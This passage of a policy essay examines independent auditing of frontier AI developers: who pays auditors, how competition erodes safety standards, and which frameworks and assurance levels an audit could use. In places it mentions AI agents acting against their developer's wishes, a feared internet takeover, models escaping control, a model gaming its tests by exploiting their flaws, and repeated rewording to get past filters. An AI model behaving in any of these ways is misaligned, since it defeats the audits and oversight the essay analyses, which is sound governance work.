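Other critics worry about a bias in the opposite direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator from that background might exaggerate a danger, while one who hopes for a job at a developer might play it down. The two biases may not cancel out. Repeating a sample of tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, would help reveal either bias.

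Banning former employees of AI companies from auditing would remove some conflicts of interest but also much of the expertise, and the factory audits suggest that less experienced teams report fewer problems. Evaluators could instead require new staff to sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each of the top companies might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, in the same range as what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.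 Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

The fund would change who chooses and pays the assessors, as the Gujarat experiment did. But that experiment also included repeat measurements and a bonus for accuracy, so its results cannot show what the fund would achieve without them. The money in Gujarat also came from the researchers. A fund that depends on the companies under audit might become lenient towards all of them, because they all benefit from lenient assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund with money from its founding members, which makes such leniency more likely. They would involve civil society in running the fund, but contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying if the assessors embarrassed them.

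A compulsory levy would solve that problem. American law already obliges listed companies to pay most of the PCAOB's budget, but that money pays for inspecting auditors, who still depend on their clients for fees. A levy for AI audits would need legislation, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the American government prefers to let AI companies police themselves. Basing the levy on capital spending could also be unfair, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company would pay less than one that builds its own data centres.

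Competitors that pool money to buy a shared service may raise antitrust concerns. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would ease these concerns, and point out that the industry's existing AI Safety Fund started with one.

More money also may not produce more auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators lack a viable business model. But Barnes has said that METR is short of talent, not money. Both could be right, since METR has attracted far more donations than a new evaluator could expect. A fund might help smaller groups survive, but training people to understand frontier models would still take time. Until then, there would be few qualified evaluators to choose from by lottery.

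Even with a fund, the developer would still decide which models and records an evaluator saw, unless a contract or law removed that choice. Rotating evaluators frequently would make their work harder, because each new one would have to learn how the company trains its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where clients are complex. If the developer could not end such an appointment early, the evaluator would have time to learn its systems without fearing dismissal for reporting bad news.

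## How competition affects safety standards

An honest auditor is of little use if the standard has become easy to meet, so the argument's fourth premise is that competition does not weaken the standard. However, competing companies have a reason to skip costly safeguards and press for weaker rules, and inspectors who compete for customers can win them by being lenient.

### When skipping a safeguard pays

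Suppose that a company gains an amount *g* by skipping a safeguard, and that inspectors have a probability *p* of catching it and making it pay a penalty *F*. On average the company loses *p* times *F*, so if it cares only about money it will comply when

p × F ≥ g

If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be at least four times what the company gains from a breach to deter it. A company that would gain $100 million by skipping a test will run the test only if the penalty is at least $400 million. If inspectors catch one breach in twenty, the penalty must be at least $2 billion.

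A large penalty doesn't deter companies that don't expect to face it. Losing Medicare funding would ruin most hospitals, but accreditors deny accreditation to so few that hospital managers may not take the threat very seriously. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An AI evaluator that can only publish a report can influence developers only if bad publicity would hurt them enough.

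Rivals affect *g*. In the made-up example below, a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and delays its model by two months.

| What rivals do | Cost saved by skipping | Value of releasing two months earlier | g | Penalty needed at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They skip the safeguard too | $10m | $90m, from not falling behind | $100m | $400m |
| They comply, and never learn of the breach | $10m | $90m, from taking the lead | $100m | $400m |
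| They comply, and soon learn of the breach | $10m | $20m, from a brief lead | $30m | $120m |

If auditors verify that a developer's rivals are complying, the developer no longer has to fear falling behind, but it also gets a chance to pull ahead by cheating. Verification therefore doesn't always lower *g*. It does if the developer fears falling behind more than it wants to lead, or if rivals would learn of a breach quickly enough to respond.

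The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model distinguishes between motives for racing. In the "Trust" situation, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on, so proof of compliance helps most there. In "Preemption", both race anyway, and proof that one had paused would probably not stop the other.

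### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

American nuclear utilities put strong pressure on each other. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect every plant. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work where problems are easily missed.

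INPO gives each plant a grade and keeps its report confidential. It can take a plant's poor performance to the company's board and press for new managers or even a shutdown, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving it more authority. In his slides on why INPO works, James Ellis, its former head, lists insurance rates among the sources of its power. Devanney adds in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

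The utilities accepted this because an accident at any one plant would hurt all of them. The NRC, the federal regulator, makes this point in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and the title of Rees's book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, expresses the same idea. The Price-Anderson Act also made plant owners in effect each other's insurers, so a utility that tolerated a badly run plant elsewhere was risking its own money.

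World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum power in the 1980s and later about 91%. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none. These are the industry's own figures, and power output measures reliability more than safety. Every plant had both INPO's inspections and a federal regulator, so there is no comparison group to separate their effects. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear with financial regulation, count INPO's monitoring and incentives among several reasons for the industry's relative success.

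AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared liability. INPO was also backed by a strong regulator. In 2010, the co-chairman of a presidential commission considering a similar body for offshore drilling said that the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

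### Chemical plants and Responsible Care

The chemical industry also responded to a disaster, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the American chemical trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but at first no outside auditor checked whether they did.

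*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. One explanation is free riding, in which a company benefits from the programme's good name and leaves the expense to others. Another is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join. In that case, members may have been slower for reasons unrelated to the programme, so the result does not prove that joining made them worse, but it does suggest that a public promise achieved little. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

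The industry replied that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is encouraging but weak evidence for certification, because it doesn't show how much pollution the outside checks prevented. Lenox told the same newspaper in 2002 that the whole industry was becoming cleaner anyway, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A fair test would compare members with similar non-members before and after the checks began.

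In King's view, the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance, and they rely on activist groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. INPO had both features from early on. Frontier AI companies are few enough to watch one another, as the utilities did, but they compete much more directly.

### How companies can choose a lenient inspector

A hospital that dislikes its accreditor can move to another, and a company can ask several auditors what they would examine and hire the least demanding one. An inspector can keep such customers without lying, by making its visits predictable, grading a serious failure as a minor one, or accepting a document instead of going to look. Some hospital accreditors, for example, offered "blackout" dates, which hospitals would like but patients would not. CMS requires accreditors' written standards to be at least as strict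 as Medicare's, but accreditors can still compete by inspecting less thoroughly.

The clearest evidence that customers buy leniency comes from Gujarat, where plants that chose their own auditors paid too little for a proper audit and received many invented readings. The evidence for hospitals is less clear. In fiscal year 2021, DNV refused accreditation far more often than the Joint Commission did. A higher refusal rate should deter hospitals that want lenient surveys, but DNV's rate may reflect a larger share of first-time applicants, who face a tougher rule, rather than stricter surveyors. Researchers could learn more by checking whether hospitals that switch accreditors tend to do so after a bad survey and then do better in the next one.

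Competition among inspectors also has benefits. The newsletter amuse on X describes a hypothetical country where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban on building. More inspectors would mean lower fees and shorter waits, and a newcomer with a different method might find weaknesses that the others miss. The newsletter suggests letting developers carry valid evidence from one evaluator to the next, so that they don't have to repeat a year of work when they switch. Developers could then leave a slow evaluator more easily, but they could also use that freedom to avoid strict ones.

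The newsletter acknowledges that developers might shop for an agreeable evaluator, and recommends testing evaluators' performance periodically. These tests seem the most important of its safeguards, given what repeat measurements achieved in Gujarat. Inspectors can compete on price and speed without much harm if somebody else regularly checks their accuracy and can bar those who fail.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

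Competition among AI developers has already changed at least one safety framework. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy promised to stop training if a model reached a set threshold and the company could not be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version announced on 24 February 2026 dropped this unconditional pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

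Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the formula, rivals' progress had raised *g*, and the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise was damage to the company's reputation.

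The change did not weaken the safeguards Anthropic already had, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some of the more demanding safeguards it had planned, such as the high level of security called RAND Security Level 4, became recommendations for the whole industry. The new policy added regular Risk Reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. This could raise standards, but a long delay would rarely meet the cost condition.

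GovAI's first reaction to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was "rather negative", and some outsiders felt misled. One critic wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding on the company.

Anthropic's reasoning may be sincere and even correct, since a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in the lead. But every developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, none will pause. An auditor checking whether Anthropic followed its own policy could have passed the company both before and after the change. A compliance audit therefore offers little protection against competitive pressure when the developer can rewrite the standard.

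### Amodei's call to slow down

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, which his company had declined to promise to do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could act against its developer's wishes. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

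Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The evaluators' reports would help each company know whether the others were keeping their promises, which could lower *g*.

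Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

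A company gives up very little by praising a proposal. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did this, the other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. This "race to the top" is plausible where talented staff are scarce and care about safety. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company, and adopting a practice that recruits admire may be a smaller sacrifice than delaying a release. Amodei also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real",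 and by November he was proposing legislation with audits and speed limits.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between competitors to slow AI development may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. An agreement whose sole purpose was to restrict output would be illegal *per se*, meaning the court would not consider whether it made anyone safer. If the agreement were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

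Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as signs that the companies knew they were coordinating. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and needed no waiver to do so. Those talks appeared to concern safety rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

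Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that the law already permits genuine collaboration on safety, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. The government's 2014 guidance on cybersecurity offers a model for sharing technical information about threats but does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach one to defence legislation. In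 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether companies needed special protection.

Audits avoid much of this problem. Holland & Knight point out that a developer can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. The developer could also publish the evaluators' findings and still decide for itself when to release a model. A law that set the same standard for everyone would bind even companies that refuse to cooperate.

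### Whether audits would protect the largest companies

Some critics think the large developers want regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals more. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only established companies with plenty of money could bear the burden. Fixed audit costs support part of this argument. A $10 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Large companies could also keep scarce evaluators on retainer, and a small company might run out of money while waiting for one. The economist George Stigler argued more generally that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

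Another objection is that inspection would slow everyone down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This answers the worry that inspection would hold the industry back better than the worry that it would entrench large companies, because an industry can thrive with only a few large companies in it.

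Exempting small developers is a more direct answer. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare most start-ups, though a growing company would face the full cost soon after crossing the threshold. But if an exempt developer came close to the frontier, the larger companies would again have a rival that could skip the safeguards, so they would have more to gain by skipping them too.

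## What an AI developer would be audited against

The argument's fifth premise is that a standard exists by which an auditor can judge an AI developer. Several documents could serve as one, but none settles how much risk is acceptable. Only some kinds of audit require an answer to that question.

### One promise and three audits

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that before each release it will test whether its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The test has 100 multiple-choice questions. If the model answers more than 80 correctly, the developer must add a filter that blocks at least 99% of a set of harmful requests. The model scores 84, so the developer adds a filter, finds that it blocks 99% of the requests, and releases the model.

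A compliance auditor would pass this developer after checking the test logs and their dates, whether it tested the version it released, and how the filter scored.

An adequacy auditor would ask whether the test and the thresholds are good enough, and here the developer is in trouble. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and not the ability to make a weapon. A model could score 70 and still be able to talk a novice through a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The 99% target is also weak. If each harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is

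1 − 0.99ⁿ

Someone who rewords a request 200 times has an 87% chance of getting an answer, unless the developer notices and closes the account. The developer would fail the adequacy audit even though it kept every promise it made.

A *performance* audit examines whether a safeguard works in practice. A filter may block 99% of the developer's own test requests but far fewer of those a skilled attacker writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats claims about safeguard performance as separate from claims about what a model can do, and says that testers should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. It gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

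The results can also differ in other ways. For example, a developer that forgot to run a test it had promised would fail on compliance even if its filter worked perfectly.

### Developers' own frameworks

A developer's own framework is the most obvious standard for a compliance audit, because the developer has already agreed to it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outsider could carry out such an audit. It notes that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning these reviews.

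A reviewer could use the framework as written or first break it into *controls*, which are specific, checkable actions. A promise to run a virus test might become three controls: a named team tests the final version of the model, a manager outside that team signs the result, and nobody can release the model without that signature. Alternatively, the reviewer could grade how mature each process is, for instance whether staff improvise the testing each time or follow a documented routine.

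The value of a review would depend heavily on these choices. In the most basic version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm compares material such as organisation charts and public documents with the framework as written. The developer then announces the review but does not delay any actions because of it. In the most thorough version, domain experts examine the company's code and monitoring systems every year. The developer publishes a summary and postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas.

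Even a thorough auditor can find violations only if a developer's safety framework makes definite commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most of the twelve developers it studied used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so an auditor could not find them in breach for failing to pause. Many thresholds use words like "severe" without any measurable condition, and the frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them breaking a rule.

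Compliance audits will give developers a reason to promise less if customers or regulators reward clean audit reports and ignore what the developer promised. A developer that writes "we will not release a model that scores above 80" risks failing an audit, while one that writes "we will take the score into account" does not. A developer can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

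### The EU's Code of Practice

A standard that someone else writes removes some of these problems. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet part of the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that these companies may comply with the Act by other means, and that from August 2026 the Commission could demand information, gain access to models or recall them.

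Companies that sign the chapter must create a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date. They must analyse each systemic risk and commit to estimating its likelihood and severity. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while companies' own policies fully cover only information security.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable, but qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may be able to use it often.

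CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. For an auditor, its main advantage over a company's own framework is that a weak framework can itself be a breach, so the company can't pass just by following what it wrote.

The Code still leaves each signatory to define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable. The term "state-of-the-art" may not help much if regulators take it to mean the best that companies currently do. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every point would score only 51% overall, and 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds.

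### ISO's standard for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation must assess risks, choose controls for them, audit itself and keep improving. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what a body needs, including competent auditors, before it can certify others against ISO/IEC 42001.

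ISO/IEC 42001 can apply both to a bank that uses a chatbot and to a company that trains frontier models. That breadth is useful to the bank's customers, but it means the standard contains no test for dangerous capabilities and no score above which a developer must stop. Each organisation sets its own risk criteria. In this respect, the standard resembles the core elements of antibiotic stewardship, which a hospital could meet largely on paper.

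Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had gained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also holds one for ISO 27001, an older information security standard, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls, according to Homewood and colleagues. An information security certificate is relevant to the theft of model weights, but it does not show whether the model would help someone make a weapon, or whether managers listened to staff who said that it would. The breast-implant maker PIP held a certificate for its quality system while it was committing fraud.

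The table shows how far an auditor could get with each document.

| Standard | Who sets the requirements | Compliance | Adequacy | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | The developer | Yes, where the wording is precise | No | Only if the framework sets a target for the safeguard |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Independent experts | Yes | Partly: a poor framework can be a breach, but signatories define acceptable risk | Partly: outsiders must evaluate models, with exemptions |
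| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international standards committee | Yes, for the management system | Very little | No fixed level |

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more than any one of these documents requires. They define *frontier AI auditing* as rigorous work by third parties who use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors can verify a claim without an outside standard, because the claim itself specifies what has to be true, but they need one to evaluate practices. The paper suggests combining the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice.

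The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- *Intentional misuse*, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud.
- *Unintended behaviour*, from an AI system that deletes important files to one that escapes human control.
- *Information security*, including the theft of model weights or users' data and tampering with models.
- *Emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

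They leave out wider effects on society, such as the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI, because these are harder to trace to one company's actions.

The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because accurate findings about one model can still give a false picture of the company's safety. The public product may be well protected while staff use an internal version with more capabilities and fewer filters. A developer can loosen a filter the day after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out in pieces during a long task that involves other software. A company can also guard its public service carefully but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server.

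Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to expire when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Hospital accreditation lasts up to three years, but an accurate finding about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in the same paper describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

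| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor could find or miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Finds glaring problems in that system; misses any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | Some of the inner workings of important models; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Finds negligence and cherry-picked results; misses long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
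| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed records of computing use; authority to examine anything | Finds most concealment; may miss very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Finds deliberate deception, even by a determined company; may miss completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

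For the virus test, an AAL-1 auditor would ask the model their own questions and read the developer's report, but would mostly take the developer's word for how it had run the test. According to the paper, one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. This would expose a developer that ran the test five times and reported only the best result. It would also show whether the managers who approved the release had followed the rule. The auditor would still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

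An AAL-3 auditor would follow the release decision as it happened, and automated monitoring would reveal if the developer later weakened the filter. The developer would not be allowed to pay for the audit. The remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is for people who believe the developer would cheat if it could, perhaps by secretly running a copy of the model without the filter. Brundage and colleagues take this level of suspicion from arms control, and think the United States and China might need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

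For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company could be, for example, one that had released a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Practice has not yet reached even the lowest level. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, well short of the few weeks expected for AAL-1.

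The paper acknowledges several gaps. It deals mainly with models whose weights the developer keeps private, and it assumes a wealthy, mostly Western setting, although China also produces frontier models. Many of its proposals would work better with strong whistleblower protections and laws requiring developers to disclose more, because auditors have little to verify when a company makes few claims.

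Brundage and colleagues know of no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that is both widely accepted and detailed enough, which is the most serious gap for premise 5. Existing rules mostly require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. An auditor can be surer of the facts at AAL-4 than at AAL-1, but the higher level does not help them judge whether an 80-question threshold is too high.

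### What the industry wants from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, has a narrower idea of outside assessment. It says that third parties can serve three functions, and it excludes auditing in general and compliance with regulations from its discussion.

In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work. They might rerun a test, review whether it measures the right thing, or follow the developer's reasoning from the results to the decision. In *robustness* assessment, they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff, for example by designing a biology test that the company could not.

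Confirmation can address both compliance and the adequacy of a test. Robustness assessment comes closest to a performance audit. Supplementation is useful, but it counts as a first-party check if the developer directs the outsiders. A developer's statement that it "worked with third parties" could refer to any of these, so readers need to know what the outsiders did.

The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models' capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Even repeating a developer's test can be difficult, because it requires a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, and a model may answer the same question differently each time.

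### Grades from public documents

Some groups grade developers without access. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer. Anthropic had rewritten its policy by the time SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so individual scores may have changed.

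The results are better for governance, where the best practices of all the companies combined would score 75%, possibly because companies can copy a risk committee or an audit department from another industry but have to invent much of the risk analysis. If so, a standard for how developers make decisions could be ready well before one for how much risk is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than the frameworks. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, news reports and answers from the five companies that completed a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas.

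| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The experts faulted the leading companies on points that a compliance auditor might have to accept. For instance, they wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, but if the framework allows an override, leaders who use it are complying. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

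These grades are valuable because the graders don't need a developer's permission and can compare companies directly. But they are not audits. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It could not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish this information. Stelling and colleagues likewise scored whether a commitment appears in a framework, which does not show that the company keeps it. A developer with well-written documents but poor safety practices could therefore score well in both exercises.

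The standard behind the index is also loose. The experts weighted each indicator as they saw fit, and different experts could reasonably reach different grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, but both received a D- for them, mainly in recognition of Chinese regulation. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. An advocacy group can fairly reward companies for those things, but a company could reject the call and still follow excellent safety practices.

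### Whether it is too early to fix a standard

Methods for testing AI change so quickly that a standard written now might require auditors to use bad methods for years. Older tests treated a model like a chatbot answering a single question. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so their test results depend partly on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI reports that in one set of cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the upper limit. A standard that had fixed the limit at 10 million would have made the model look safer than it was.

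Scoring is unsettled as well. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and excluding those passes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Two careful auditors could therefore have disagreed about whether the model exceeded a 10-hour threshold, depending on whether they counted those passes.

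Developers can also train a model to do well on a fixed test without making the model any safer, an example of Goodhart's law.

These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a standard, but a standard can instead require evidence and reasons. OpenAI recommends that standards for outside evaluations require a report to state what claim the test supports, which system the evaluators tested, how much effort they allowed, and how they checked for cheating and other distortions. An evaluator could replace a chatbot quiz with a long laboratory-planning task and still meet all of these requirements. OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators test its models, and it asks them to include its own product, Codex, as a baseline. Its list is still sensible, and much of it would make a developer's weak evidence easier to spot.

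Brundage and colleagues similarly want to combine lasting goals with practices that change as AI does, under an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors. But they also warn that a flexible standard lets developers look for an auditor who accepts weak reasons. Hospitals once had similar freedom to choose which stewardship data to report.

It is therefore safer for a standard to be flexible about which test a developer uses than about the rules for using it. A standard could already require a developer to test the version it will release, record before the test what result would stop the release, and explain to an auditor why it chose that threshold. These requirements don't depend on which biology questions are currently best. Recording the threshold in advance would also stop a developer from changing it after seeing the score.

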